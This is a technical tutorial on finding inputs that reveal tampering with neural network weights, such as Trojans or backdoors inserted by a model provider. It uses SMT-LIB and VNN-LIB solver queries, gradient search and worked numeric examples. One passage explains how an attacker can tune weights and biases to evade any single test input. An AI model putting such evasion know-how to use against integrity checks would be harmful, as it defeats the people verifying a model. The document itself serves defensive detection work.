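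A better argument for ties assumes that tampering shifts K nearly tied scores at random, without favouring any class. The original label then stays on top about once in K times, so a two-way tie would reveal the change about half the time and a ten-way tie about nine times in ten. The score of He and colleagues ranks the two-way tie higher. With softmax outputs and the last layer watched, the factor in front of ‖A‖² + 1 is 0.25 for the two-way tie and 0.09 for the ten-way tie. Their score measures how far the probabilities move, but an owner who receives only a label needs the top class to change.

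Gao and colleagues point out that an input on the boundary can still fail to reveal tampering if the boundary hardly moves there. Their method therefore looks for inputs with large logits and penalises the variance between those logits, which keeps the classes close together. It then moves the input across the boundary in very small steps and keeps the images just before and just after the crossing. If the boundary later shifts in either direction, one of the two images is likely to change its label. However, the search starts from random pixels, so a provider could recognise the results more easily than altered photographs.

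SDBF, a 2025 method by Bai and colleagues, serves both aims by favouring steep parts of the boundary, and it also selects inputs that are spread over different stretches of it. MiSentry, a 2024 method by Chaoxiang He and others, instead uses the variance of predictions across a local ensemble of models, according to a summary by Hu and colleagues. It therefore depends less on a formula for small changes, but its results depend on the models in the ensemble.

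Language models need almost the opposite of a tie, since a prompt with many likely continuations gives varying answers even if nobody has touched the weights. For RESF, Hu and colleagues therefore maximise

J(x) = ‖∇H(x)‖ − λH(x)

H is now the entropy of the next word's distribution, ∇H lists its derivatives with respect to the weights, and λ sets how strongly the search penalises uncertainty. The first term favours prompts whose entropy is sensitive to the weights, and the second favours prompts whose next word is predictable.

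Hu and colleagues derive the first term from a lower bound on how much the whole distribution changes with the weights, but this bound can be far below the true value. If all words are equally likely, the entropy is at its maximum, so its gradient is 0 even though a weight change may shift the individual probabilities. This matters little for RESF, which avoids such prompts anyway.

The search must also handle a domain that is not convex, because no word lies halfway between two others. It first takes 500 steps to adjust the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model, then 200 steps to replace them with pieces of text. Generating 100 prompts for a model with 7 billion weights took about eight hours on two Nvidia H20 cards, or nearly five minutes per prompt.

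The prompts look like gibberish and have high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. On one small model, a typical prompt had a perplexity of about 5,729, compared with 22 for ordinary text of the same length. Hu and colleagues reduced the perplexity to 32 by splitting each prompt into four pieces, spacing them out in 100 tokens of normal text, and optimising the pieces together.

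## Writing the network and the wanted input as a solver query

The owner describes the network, the weight change and the wanted input to an SMT solver as a list of conditions written in SMT-LIB. The solver works from these conditions, whereas gradient ascent runs and differentiates the network.

### The network as a list of conditions

Suppose the owner of the toy network, with h = max(x − y, 0) and the logit 4h − 1, again wants an input for which raising the weight 4 to 5 moves the logit by at least 0.5. The complete query is

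```
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(declare-const z Real)
(declare-const h Real)
(declare-const logit Real)

(assert (and (>= x 0.0) (<= x 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= y 0.0) (<= y 1.0)))
(assert (= z (- x y)))
(assert (= h (ite (> z 0.0) z 0.0)))
(assert (= logit (- (* 4.0 h) 1.0)))

(assert (>= h 0.5))
(check-sat)
(get-value (x y))
```

SMT-LIB puts each operator before its arguments, so `(- x y)` means x − y. `declare-const` introduces an unknown number and `assert` adds a condition. `ite` means if-then-else, so h equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The last `assert` encodes the owner's demand, since the logit moves by exactly h. `check-sat` starts the search, and `get-value` prints the input if the solver finds one.

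The solver treats each equality as a condition that must hold, so it can reason from inputs to outputs or from outputs to inputs. From h ≥ 0.5, it can infer that z is positive, so h = z and x ≥ y + 0.5. Any permitted x and y that satisfy the last inequality are a solution.

A bigger network needs more lines of the same kind, with an equality for each neuron's weighted sum and an if-then-else for each ReLU. The smallest network that Docena and colleagues tested takes grey images of 14 × 14 pixels and has hidden layers of 30, 20 and 10 neurons and a single logit. It has 6,751 weights and biases and 60 ReLUs, and its query fills 7,853 lines, or 354 kilobytes. Their largest network, with 25,051 weights and biases and 180 ReLUs, needs 26,753 lines. The file therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights and stays small. The ReLUs make the query hard to solve because each has two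 cases, so 60 of them allow 2⁶⁰ combinations, about a billion billion.

There are other ways to write the same network. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, express a ReLU as a choice between two cases:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

The encoding by Eleftheriadis and colleagues has the same meaning but introduces many intermediate variables. For a pair of networks with 784 inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs each, it has 32,424 variables, whereas one variable per input, two per hidden neuron and one per output would total 844. They list removing the intermediate variables as a future improvement.

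### Why the query stops at the logit

The sigmoid and softmax functions contain exponentials, which, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues note, most SMT solvers cannot handle. Docena and colleagues therefore end the encoding at the logit and translate conditions on the probability into conditions on the logit. Because the sigmoid always rises, a minimum probability p corresponds to exactly one minimum logit:

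σ(z) ≥ p is equivalent to z ≥ log(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.8 the right-hand side is log 4, so "probability at least 0.8" becomes "logit at least 1.386".

This works for one probability at a time. A minimum difference between two probabilities has no single equivalent in logits, so the owner still needs both ε̄ and the lower bound on the original logit.

With softmax, even a minimum for one probability involves every logit. Class t has a probability of at least 0.8 when e^(z_t) is at least four times the sum of the other exponentials. With K classes, the owner can again replace the sum by K − 1 times its largest term and require, for every other class j,

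z_t − z_j ≥ log(4(K − 1))

For forty classes the gap is about 5.05. This linear condition is stricter than necessary, so the solver may return "unsat" even though a suitable input exists. The owner can then try the weaker condition z_t − z_j ≥ log 4, which every suitable input must meet. If the solver returns "unsat" again, no suitable input exists.

### The general query

Docena and colleagues build their query from seven clauses. Here, v₀ is the natural image, F is the function that computes the logits, and z_t and z'_t are the logits that N and N' give the target class t.

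| Clause | What it states |
|---|---|
| x = v₀ + γ | The test input is the natural image plus an alteration γ, with one unknown per pixel |
| x ∈ S | The input lies in the permitted space S, for example within the pixel range |
| x satisfies C | The input meets any further conditions C, such as a particular label |
| z = F(W, x) | z contains the logits of the reference network |
| z' = F(W + δ, x) | z' contains the logits after the weight change |
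| aᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ bᵢ | Each watched weight changes by an amount in an assumed range |
| z'_t − z_t ≥ ε̄ or z_t − z'_t ≥ ε̄ | The target logit moves by at least ε̄ in either direction |

The solver has to find γ, and the owner supplies the rest. The owner must also decide whether the query covers one particular change δ or the whole range, which affects what an answer proves.

Taken literally, the fourth and fifth clauses encode the network twice and double the number of ReLUs. A full second copy is often unnecessary because a weight change cannot affect earlier layers, so both networks can share the variables for all layers before the first altered one. If an attacker changes only the weights into the third hidden layer of the 30-20-10 network, the query needs a second copy of only ten ReLUs, which makes 70 in total instead of 120. If only the output weights change, no ReLU needs a second copy.

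### The Trojan query

All the experiments in the 2021 paper use a special case of this query, in which only the output weights change. Docena and colleagues split these into a group e, which the attacker raises, and a group d, which the attacker lowers or leaves alone. With A_e and A_d for the last hidden activations that these weights multiply, and b for the bias, the two logits are

z_t = w_e · A_e + w_d · A_d + b

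z'_t = (w_e + δ_e) · A_e + (w_d + δ_d) · A_d + b

Everything except the terms with δ cancels when the first is subtracted from the second:

z'_t − z_t = δ_e · A_e + δ_d · A_d = δ · A

The last clause of the general query thus becomes δ · A ≥ ε̄, with every δ_e positive and every δ_d zero or negative. The inequality is one-sided because this attack is meant to raise the target's logit. If the attacker also changes the bias, the owner adds that change to the left-hand side.

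In the experiment with the speed-limit sign and ε̄ = 1, Docena and colleagues let the solver alter every pixel. The trained weights lay between 0 and 1, and the assumed attack raised the largest 30 per cent of the output weights by 0.05 to 0.25 each.

Ten neurons feed the output, so the attack raises three weights. If each rises by 0.25 and the other seven stay the same, the solver must find an input for which those three neurons' activations sum to at least 4. If each rises by only 0.05, the sum must be at least 20. Lowering the other seven weights makes the task harder. If they each fall by 0.02 and their neurons' activations sum to 10, the logit loses 0.2, so with the three raised weights up by 0.25 each, the first three activations must sum to at least 4.8.

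The solver Z3 found an altered sign that changed the attacked network's probability by 7.44 percentage points.

### Conditions on the input

The experiments used three kinds of condition: an alteration added to a natural image, a fixed original label, and a minimum logit change. The other conditions discussed here can be written in the same language, but Docena and colleagues report no runs with them.

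To keep the input close to v₀, the owner can limit the change to each pixel:

−r ≤ γᵢ ≤ r for every pixel i

Gradient ascent handles this limit equally well, by clipping each pixel to its permitted range. The owner can also limit the total change. SMT-LIB then needs an extra variable uᵢ for each pixel, with

uᵢ ≥ γᵢ and uᵢ ≥ −γᵢ for every i, and u₁ + … + uₙ ≤ R

Projection onto this set takes more work than clipping but is still exact, because the set is convex.

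Whole numbers are a minor difficulty for images. The query can declare an integer p between 0 and 255 and set x = p/255, while a gradient search rounds at the end and moves each pixel by at most half a brightness level. Rounding is riskier for categories. Suppose a form has two possible answers, encoded by c₁ and c₂, exactly one of which must be 1. The condition is

c₁ + c₂ = 1, and each of c₁ and c₂ equals 0 or 1

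Now suppose the logit's reaction to tampering is c₁ − max(c₁ − c₂, 0), which equals the smaller of c₁ and c₂. A gradient search that permits fractions ends at c₁ = c₂ = 0.5 with a reaction of 0.5, but both valid answers give a reaction of 0. A solver excludes the fractional answer. Gradient search can also avoid it by fixing the category and running a separate search for each one. When there are few combinations, the only drawback is the extra running time.

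The same remedy works for separate regions. An owner with two natural images, v and u, can cover alterations of both in one query:

(|xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ r for every i) or (|xᵢ − uᵢ| ≤ r for every i)

A gradient search that starts near v will usually stay there, because projection returns each small step to the nearest region. To search near u, it has to restart there. The number of restarts needed multiplies with each independent choice. For example, ten features with two permitted ranges each form 1,024 regions. A solver has the same number of combinations to check, but it can rule out many at once if they fail for the same reason.

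Relations between features are also easy to state. A query about an invoice might require total = net + tax, and one about an image might require neighbouring pixels i and j to change by similar amounts:

−s ≤ γᵢ − γⱼ ≤ s

These conditions are linear and define a convex set, so gradient ascent can still project onto it. Finding the nearest permitted input, however, requires solving a small optimisation problem at each step. For a sum such as the invoice total, the search can leave out the total and calculate it from the other two values. An if-then rule such as "If the customer is exempt, tax = 0" is harder to handle because it splits the inputs into separate regions. The gradient search again needs either one run per case or a penalty for breaking the rule. With a penalty, the search may return an input that slightly breaks the rule.

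### Conditions on the network's response

To fix the original label as c, the query requires z_c > z_j for every other class j. With a single logit, as in the traffic-sign experiment, this condition is z < 0. A gradient search has to penalize inputs with the wrong label or discard them.

Gradient ascent tries to make the logit change as large as possible, whereas a solver stops at the first input whose change reaches ε̄. An owner who wants a stronger input can raise ε̄ and run the solver again. If the solver returns "sat" at 1 and "unsat" at 4, the owner can try 2.5 next and keep halving the range until it is narrow enough or the solver returns "unknown".

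With several classes, a large logit change may be invisible. If tampering raises every logit by 1, softmax returns exactly the same probabilities. When all the output weights may change, the owner should therefore require the target to gain on each of the other classes:

(z'_t − z'_j) − (z_t − z_j) ≥ ε̄ for every j other than t

If only the output weights change, and not the biases, this becomes (δ_t − δ_j) · A ≥ ε̄, where δ_t and δ_j are the changes to the weights that feed logits t and j.

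An owner who sees only labels needs the top label to change. Eleftheriadis and colleagues encode this condition to test whether two networks always choose the same class. They first define "class i is on top" by comparing its logit with all the others, with ties going to the lower-numbered class. The labels differ if

for some pair of different classes i and k, i is on top in N and k is on top in N'

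With forty classes there are 1,560 such pairs. If the owner fixes the original label c, 39 alternatives are enough:

z'_j > z'_c for at least one class j other than c

A sensible query adds a margin μ on both sides so that rounding cannot flip either label. For the traffic-sign network, the conditions would be z ≤ −μ and z + δ · A ≥ μ. Gradient ascent cannot work on the label itself, because the label is constant almost everywhere and changes only in jumps. It can instead increase z'_j − z'_c for one rival class at a time if δ is known, or look for near-ties if it isn't. Neither approach guarantees that the label will change.

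The owner may also want particular neurons to be active. He and colleagues select inputs for this after the search, but a query can demand it from the start:

aⱼ ≥ 4 for every neuron j in the chosen set

After finding one input, the owner can run the query again for neurons that the input left inactive. If the solver returns "unsat", no permitted alteration of this image activates them all to that degree, and the owner can try a smaller set or another image. A gradient search can add a reward for each chosen neuron. The reward should depend on the neuron's weighted sum before the ReLU, because an inactive neuron's output stays at 0 and its gradient is zero. Rewards for different neurons may still conflict, and a failed search does not show whether the combination is impossible.

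### Conditions without a convenient formula

Euclidean distance is simple for gradient ascent but awkward for a solver. The condition

γ₁² + … + γₙ² ≤ R²

contains squares, so it falls outside linear arithmetic. Eleftheriadis and colleagues define a Euclidean version of their output comparison but do not support it in their program. The owner can replace the condition with a stricter linear one by limiting each pixel's change to R/√n, which for 196 pixels is R/14. Any input that the solver finds will then respect the Euclidean limit. But this replacement excludes images in which a few pixels change a lot, so "unsat" says nothing about those. To rule them out too, the owner can limit each pixel to R, which permits everything inside the Euclidean limit and more.

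A solver cannot use the instruction "looks natural" at all without a formula for it. A small r is a crude substitute. Another option is to put a generator, a network that produces images from a few numbers, in front of the classifier:

x = G(u), with each number in u in a fixed range

The solver then searches over u instead of the pixels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that use such generators. In one, five numbers, including the distance to another vehicle, control an image of the road ahead. In another, the generator applies a shear to handwritten digits.

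The result looks natural only if the generator produces natural images throughout the permitted range. The query must also include all of the generator's neurons, which adds to the solver's main difficulty. Gradient ascent can use the same generator by differentiating through it, so the generator gives the solver no advantage in expressiveness.

### Queries over two networks

Transcribing a network into an SMT-LIB file can introduce mistakes. Specialised verification programs instead read the network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format, and the conditions from a second file in the VNN-LIB language. They usually search for inputs that make a network misbehave, but a sensitive input can also be specified as an input that meets stated conditions.

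Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed only one network per query. To compare N with N', people had to merge them into a single ONNX file first. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that the program then checks a different file from those in use and cannot share what it learns about one copy with the other. Version 2.0, which Daggitt (2025) announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, removes the restriction. After a line with the version number, the toy query could read

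```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Z real [1]))

(declare-network M
  (isomorphic-to N)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output U real [1]))

(assert (and (== X[0] V[0]) (== X[1] V[1])))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (>= (- U[0] Z[0]) 0.5))
```

M stands for the modified network N', since names cannot contain an apostrophe. The owner supplies one ONNX file with the weight 4 and one with the weight 5. `isomorphic-to` declares that the two networks have the same structure but may have different weights, which lets the program reuse its deductions. The first assertion gives both networks the same input, and the last requires the logits to differ by at least 0.5.

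The type `real` lets the program treat the networks as exact functions on real numbers, but computers run them with rounding. An input that barely meets a condition in exact arithmetic may therefore fail it when the network is run. The 2026 competition ran each returned input through a fixed version of ONNX software and gave points if the result met the output conditions or missed them by no more than 0.0001. An owner can avoid such borderline cases by making the conditions in the query slightly stricter than necessary.

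A VNN-LIB query can set conditions on inputs, outputs and hidden neurons, but the weights stay in the ONNX files. M must therefore be one specific modified network, unless the owner builds the weight changes into the model as extra inputs. The language also has no way to say "for every δ", and no exponentials or trigonometric functions. Ladner and colleagues describe a power-grid benchmark whose proposers put the sines and cosines in the network file instead. An owner could do the same with the sigmoid, which several of the competing programs support, and state the 0.01 threshold in terms of probabilities.

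The Trojan query needs only one network. In version 2.0, the owner can name the last hidden layer with `declare-hidden` and write δ · A ≥ ε̄ as a condition on it. In version 1.0, the owner can instead add an output neuron to N with weights δ and no bias. Its output is δ · A, the amount by which the target logit would move.

Support for the new version is still uneven. According to Roy and colleagues, a program may declare that it accepts only single-network queries. At the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a version 2.0 file, and the programs could handle most of these files. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, added support for several networks at once. The secondary track included 50 queries named `isomorphic_acasxu_2026`. The name suggests pairs of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with matching structures, but Ladner and colleagues had not yet received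 a description of the queries.

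## Choosing which weight changes the input must reveal

A solver query has to state which weight change δ the input must reveal, but the owner doesn't know what the provider has done to the weights. Ideally, one input would expose any change. Docena and colleagues start from this ideal, which asks for an input x such that

for every network N' that differs from N, N'(x) ≠ N(x)

### Why no input reveals every change

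Taken literally, this query has no solution, because some weight changes leave the output the same for all inputs. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes two that work in every fully connected ReLU network. An attacker can reorder the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. In the toy network with h = max(x − y, 0) and the logit 4h − 1, doubling the incoming weights doubles h, and halving the outgoing weight from 4 to 2 cancels the effect. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) point out in *Not all solutions are created equal* that modern networks have far more weights than they need, so many other sets of weights also produce the same behaviour.

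These changes are harmless to anyone who only uses the network's answers, so the owner could exclude them from the query. But any single input also misses changes that do matter. Suppose the owner of the toy network tests x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, where h = 0.8. If an attacker raises the weight on h from 4 to 5 and lowers the bias from −1 to −1.8, the logit there is 5 × 0.8 − 1.8 = 2.2, the same as before. But at x = 1 and y = 0, it rises from 3.0 to 3.2. The attacker could evade any other single test by raising the weight to 5 and lowering the bias by the value of h at that input.

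A change is harder to hide from several inputs than from one. If the last hidden layer has ten neurons, the output layer has ten weights and a bias, so one unchanged logit gives only one equation for eleven unknown changes. With eleven inputs whose activations are sufficiently different, any change to the output layer alters at least one of the eleven logits. Even then, a small enough change moves every logit by less than the detection threshold, so the claim by He and colleagues that customers can detect "arbitrary changes" to their models cannot be literally true.

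Docena and colleagues also give a more careful version of the ideal that covers only attacks of a chosen type and counts only differences above β̄. This version can have a solution if the chosen type excludes attacks too weak to cause a difference above β̄.

### Why "for every" is expensive

Multiplying unknowns adds to the computation. A term such as 4h is linear when the owner knows the weight, but if the weight may change by an unknown δ, the term becomes (4 + δ)h, which contains the product of the unknowns δ and h.

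*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows how much difficulty such products can add. Without ReLUs and with fixed weights, the usual verification questions become linear programs, which computers solve efficiently. If each weight may instead vary within its own range, even deciding whether some permitted weights and input produce a given output becomes very hard. It is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problem stays this hard even if the ranges narrow as the network grows. However, the proof uses networks in which two connections share a weight, as in convolutional networks. Wurm leaves open whether the result holds when every connection has its own weight, as in the networks that Docena and colleagues tested.

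The order of the quantifiers also slows the solver, which has to find one x and then show that it works for all of infinitely many δ. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, note that a well-known exact method for such formulas takes doubly exponential time, so its running time can grow like 2^(2ⁿ) for n variables. That is about four billion for n = 5 and eighteen billion billion for n = 6. In the traffic-sign query, n includes 196 pixels as well as the weight changes.

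Docena and colleagues say the full query is decidable in principle but takes a lot of computation. They replace it with a query about a "typical instantiation" of one kind of attack, the Trojan.

### The typical Trojan

For the traffic-sign query, Docena and colleagues assume a typical Trojan that raises the largest 30 per cent of the output weights by 0.05 to 0.25 each and lowers the rest or leaves them unchanged. They take this pattern from earlier work on Trojans. They keep the increases few and small because an attacker wants to stay unnoticed, although 0.25 is still a large rise for trained weights between 0 and 1. They chose these figures independently of the Trojan they later simulated, so the test did not simply return the change they had put in.

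Assuming that only the output weights change is a bigger simplification. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) says that last-layer changes represent many practical modifications, including fine-tuning. That is plausible when someone deliberately keeps the earlier layers fixed. But according to work that Docena and colleagues cite, a Trojan can inflate weights from a layer near the middle of the network to the output. If hidden weights change, the last hidden activations A change too, and δ · A no longer gives the full change in the logit.

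### Some change, a typical change or every change

A range such as 0.05 to 0.25 can enter a query in three ways:

- **Free δ:** the solver may choose any δ in the range along with the input. "Sat" means that the input reveals at least one of the assumed changes.
- **Typical δ:** the owner picks one value for each weight, perhaps the middle of its range. "Sat" means that the input reveals that particular change.
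- **Every δ:** the input has to work for all values in the range. "Sat" means that it reveals every assumed change.

The 2021 paper leaves unclear which of these the solver received. Its general query contains the expression "∀δᵢ : δᵢ ∈ [a, b]ᵢ", joined by "and" to the threshold condition. The symbol ∀ means "for every", which suggests that the query covers every δ in the range. But read strictly, the expression means that every number lies in the range, which is false. A query covering every δ in the range would need to state that if δ lies in the range, then the logit moves by at least ε̄.

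The accompanying text lists δ among the values the owner supplies, which suggests a typical δ. The Trojan query drops the ∀ and requires only the right signs, δ_d ≤ 0 < δ_e. If the solver received those conditions without further numbers, δ was free. Docena and colleagues report ranges for the raised weights but no single values, so their description of the experiment doesn't settle whether δ was supplied or free.

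### How the quantifier disappears for output weights

When only the output weights change, an every-δ query is no harder than the others. Write lᵢ and uᵢ for the lower and upper ends of the range for δᵢ. The logit moves by δ · A, the sum of the products δᵢAᵢ. Each Aᵢ is the output of a ReLU, so it is never negative, and each product δᵢAᵢ is smallest when δᵢ = lᵢ. Since every weight can be at its lower end at the same time, the smallest possible movement is l · A. The statement "for every δ in the range, δ · A ≥ ε̄" is therefore equivalent to

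l · A ≥ ε̄

The lower ends are known numbers, so this is a linear condition on the activations. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule to multiply a ReLU's output by a weight known only to lie in some range.

The free-δ query simplifies in the same way, because the solver does best by choosing the upper ends. The three queries then differ only in the numbers that multiply the activations:

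| Query | Condition on the activations |
|---|---|
| Free δ | u · A ≥ ε̄ |
| Typical δ | δ · A ≥ ε̄ for one chosen δ |
| Every δ | l · A ≥ ε̄ |

The upper ends of the ranges don't appear in the every-δ condition, so an input that reveals all rises from 0.05 to 0.25 also reveals a rise of 5. The lower ends matter a great deal, and Docena and colleagues give no lower end for the weights that the attacker may lower. If those weights can fall without limit, an input reveals every change only if their neurons output exactly 0, so the owner has to set a limit.

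In the traffic-sign query with ε̄ = 1, a free δ requires the activations of the three neurons with raised weights to sum to at least 4. An every-δ query requires those three activations to sum to at least 24 if the other seven weights can each fall by up to 0.02 and their neurons' activations sum to 10.

The owner must also know the direction of at least some changes. If every weight could move either up or down, all the lower ends would be negative, and l · A could never be positive. Accepting a fall in the logit as well as a rise does not help, because the range still includes δ = 0, which leaves the logit unchanged. Rounding to 8 bits has this problem because it moves some weights up and others down. An owner who knows the rounding method can compute the rounded weights and use that single δ in the query instead of a range.

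An owner who is unsure which weights the attacker will raise can list the possible choices and require the input to reveal every one. There are 120 ways to choose three weights out of ten, and each adds one linear condition. If the other weights stay the same, the activations of even the three least active neurons must sum to 20, which may be impossible.

With several classes, the target's gain over another class j is smallest when the changes to the target's weights equal their lower bounds l_t and the changes to class j's weights equal their upper bounds u_j. The condition is then (l_t − u_j) · A ≥ ε̄ for every other class j.

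### A worked example

The following network is an invented example and does not come from any of the papers. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)

h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

Both feed a single logit. The owner expects an attack to raise the first output weight by 0.05 to 0.25 and to lower the second by at most 0.1, so δ₁ lies in [0.05, 0.25] and δ₂ in [−0.1, 0]. The logit must rise by at least 0.03. An every-δ query with the quantifier written out would contain

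```
(assert (forall ((d1 Real) (d2 Real))
  (=> (and (<= 0.05 d1 0.25) (<= (- 0.1) d2 0.0))
      (>= (+ (* d1 h1) (* d2 h2)) 0.03))))
```

The lower ends reduce this to

```
(assert (>= (- (* 0.05 h1) (* 0.1 h2)) 0.03))
```

For each query, the next table gives an input that satisfies it and how much the logit changes on that input under the weakest attack in the range, δ₁ = 0.05 and δ₂ = −0.1.

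| Query | Condition | Accepted input | Movement under the weakest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free δ | 0.25h₁ ≥ 0.03 | (0.56, 0.56) | 0.006 |
| Typical δ = (0.15, −0.05) | 0.15h₁ − 0.05h₂ ≥ 0.03 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.01 |
| Every δ | 0.05h₁ − 0.1h₂ ≥ 0.03 | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.03 |

All three answers are correct, but an owner who used the free-δ input could miss an attack with one fifth of the strength needed for that input to reveal it. The input (0.8, 0.8) reveals every change in the range.

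If the owner doubles the threshold to 0.06, the every-δ query becomes unsatisfiable, because h₁ can't exceed 1 and so the left-hand side of the query's condition can't exceed 0.05. The free-δ query still accepts any input with h₁ ≥ 0.24, so the unsatisfiable result applies only to the set of changes in the every-δ query.

Gradient ascent on ‖A‖² does not use these ranges. For changes of a given length r, the largest possible movement of the logit is r‖A‖, so maximising ‖A‖² in effect answers a free-δ query in which δ may point in any direction. Here the search maximises h₁² + h₂². Its result depends heavily on the starting point:

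- From (0.6, 0.5), both neurons output 0.1. Raising x₂ would increase h₁ exactly as fast as it decreases h₂, so x₂ stays at 0.5 while x₁ rises to 1. The search stalls at (1, 0.5), where both neurons output 0.5. A change of δ = (0.1, −0.1) then moves the logit by 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.
- From (0.6, 0.51), h₁ starts slightly larger, so x₂ rises as well. The search reaches (1, 1), where h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. The logit moves by δ₁, which is at least 0.05, so this input reveals every change in the range.
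- From (0.6, 0.49), h₂ starts slightly larger and x₂ falls. The search reaches (1, 0), where h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. The logit now moves by δ₂, so the input misses any attack that lowers the second weight by less than 0.03.

The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) have the same score, so the owner cannot use the score to pick the better one. The owner can improve the search by maximising l · A, here 0.05h₁ − 0.1h₂. With this objective, small steps from (0.6, 0.5) lower x₁ and raise x₂ until the two are about equal, then raise both to 1. The reduction to lower ends therefore helps gradient ascent as much as it helps the solver. A gradient search can still fail if it starts where both neurons output 0, as at (0.3, 0.4).

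### When deeper weights change

The reduction doesn't work for hidden weights. Raising a hidden weight may raise the logit for one input and lower it for another, depending on which ReLUs are active, so the same end of the range is not always the worst. The owner can instead alternate between looking for an input and looking for a weight change that defeats it. Kong and colleagues describe this loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, as a general way to solve problems of the form "there is an x such that for every y":

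1. Start a list with one typical weight change.
2. Ask the solver for an input that reveals every change on the list.
3. Keep that input fixed and search the whole range for a change that moves the logit by less than ε̄.
4. If such a change exists, add it to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise, the input reveals every change in the range.

If step 2 returns "unsat", no permitted input reveals the whole range, since none reveals even the changes on the list.

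The invented network doesn't need the loop, but it shows how the loop works. With (0.15, −0.05) on the list, the solver may return the input (0.6, 0.6). This input fails to reveal the change (0.05, 0), which moves the logit only 0.01. With both changes on the list, the solver may return (0.9, 0.7), where h₁ = 0.6 and h₂ = 0.2. This input fails to reveal the change (0.05, −0.1), which also moves the logit only 0.01. With that change added to the list, the solver can return (0.8, 0.8), and step 3 finds no change that this input fails to reveal.

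Some solvers run a similar loop internally. *An Instantiation-Based Approach for Solving Quantified Linear Arithmetic* (2015) builds one into an SMT solver, so a user can write "for every" in the query and the solver handles the repetition. That method is meant for linear formulas, but a query with unknown hidden weights contains products of unknowns. If the owner runs the loop outside the solver, step 2 has no such products because every change on the list consists of known numbers.

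The list makes step 2 larger with each round. If the attack changes the weights into the third hidden layer of the 30-20-10 network, each change on the list adds another copy of that layer's ten ReLUs. Twenty changes would raise the number of ReLUs from 60 to 260, more than the 180 in the largest network that Docena and colleagues tried.

Step 3 is simplest when only one layer changes. The input is fixed, so the activations before that layer are known, and each unknown weight change multiplies a known number. Only the later ReLUs make the search hard. If two layers change, unknowns multiply each other again.

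The loop may also run forever. Kong and colleagues explain that it is guaranteed to finish when there are finitely many candidates, but with real-valued inputs it can keep producing new candidates that barely fail. An owner can prevent this by making step 2 slightly stricter than step 3, for example by requiring the logit to move by at least 0.031 in step 2 while step 3 searches for changes that move it by less than 0.03. A change that moved the logit by less than 0.03 at an earlier input must then move it by at least 0.031 at each new input. Because the network is continuous, the two inputs must be some minimum distance apart, and a bounded set can contain only finitely many such inputs. The drawback is that "unsat" now rules out only inputs that reach 0.031.

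Kong and colleagues solve the same problem by narrowing down whole regions of candidates instead of proposing single points. They accept answers that are correct up to a chosen error. They improve each counterexample with a quick local search, because one that violates the condition by a wide margin eliminates more candidates. For the owner, this means adding the weight change that moves the logit least, rather than the first one found below the threshold.

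Work on verification offers tools for step 3. In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues hold an input fixed and let each weight vary by up to a set amount. They bound each ReLU between two straight lines and propagate these bounds to the logits. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum z can range from −1 to 3, its output lies between 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. When only one layer changes, this gives explicit formulas for lower and upper bounds on every logit. When several layers change, their uncertainties combine, so the researchers add interval calculations.

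The owner can use the same limits that others use to show that a label stays the same, but to show that the output moves. For weight rises of 0.05 to 0.25, the owner centres the range on a rise of 0.15 and allows 0.10 in either direction. If the lower limit on the new logit exceeds the old logit by at least ε̄, the input reveals every change in the range. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may be higher than the limit.

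Zhang and colleagues add an exact search for such inconclusive cases. They study attackers who flip bits in a network's stored weights, and check whether the network's label stays the same for all inputs in a region. Their program first calculates limits for each weight separately, then passes the unresolved weights to an exact mixed-integer solver. In tests on networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, calculating the limits was up to 30 times faster than checking every altered network individually. But their attacker changes only one weight or bias by default, whereas retraining a network to insert a Trojan can change many.

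*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest weight change needed to alter a prediction. If this value is small for an input, some slight weight change could flip its label, so the input is a promising candidate for step 2. As with a free δ, other changes of the same size may leave the label unaffected, so the owner would still have to carry out step 3.

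## Getting the solver to finish

The traffic-sign query covers one kind of attack on a small network, and Z3 still often failed to answer it. Queries about hidden weights would take even longer, because they need extra copies of some layers.

### What makes a query slow

Once the solver has fixed whether each ReLU passes its value on or outputs zero, the network is a linear function of the input. In the network from the last section, h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0). If both neurons pass their values on, h₁ + h₂ is 2x₁ − 1. If the weight changes are also known numbers, the query becomes a list of linear inequalities, which computers can usually solve very quickly even with hundreds of unknowns.

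Each ReLU can be on or off, so 60 ReLUs have 2⁶⁰ combinations. A computer that checked a million per second would need about 36,500 years to check them all. A solver avoids most of this work. If it finds that a few of the on/off choices contradict each other or the owner's conditions, it discards every combination that contains them. How much work this saves varies greatly from query to query.

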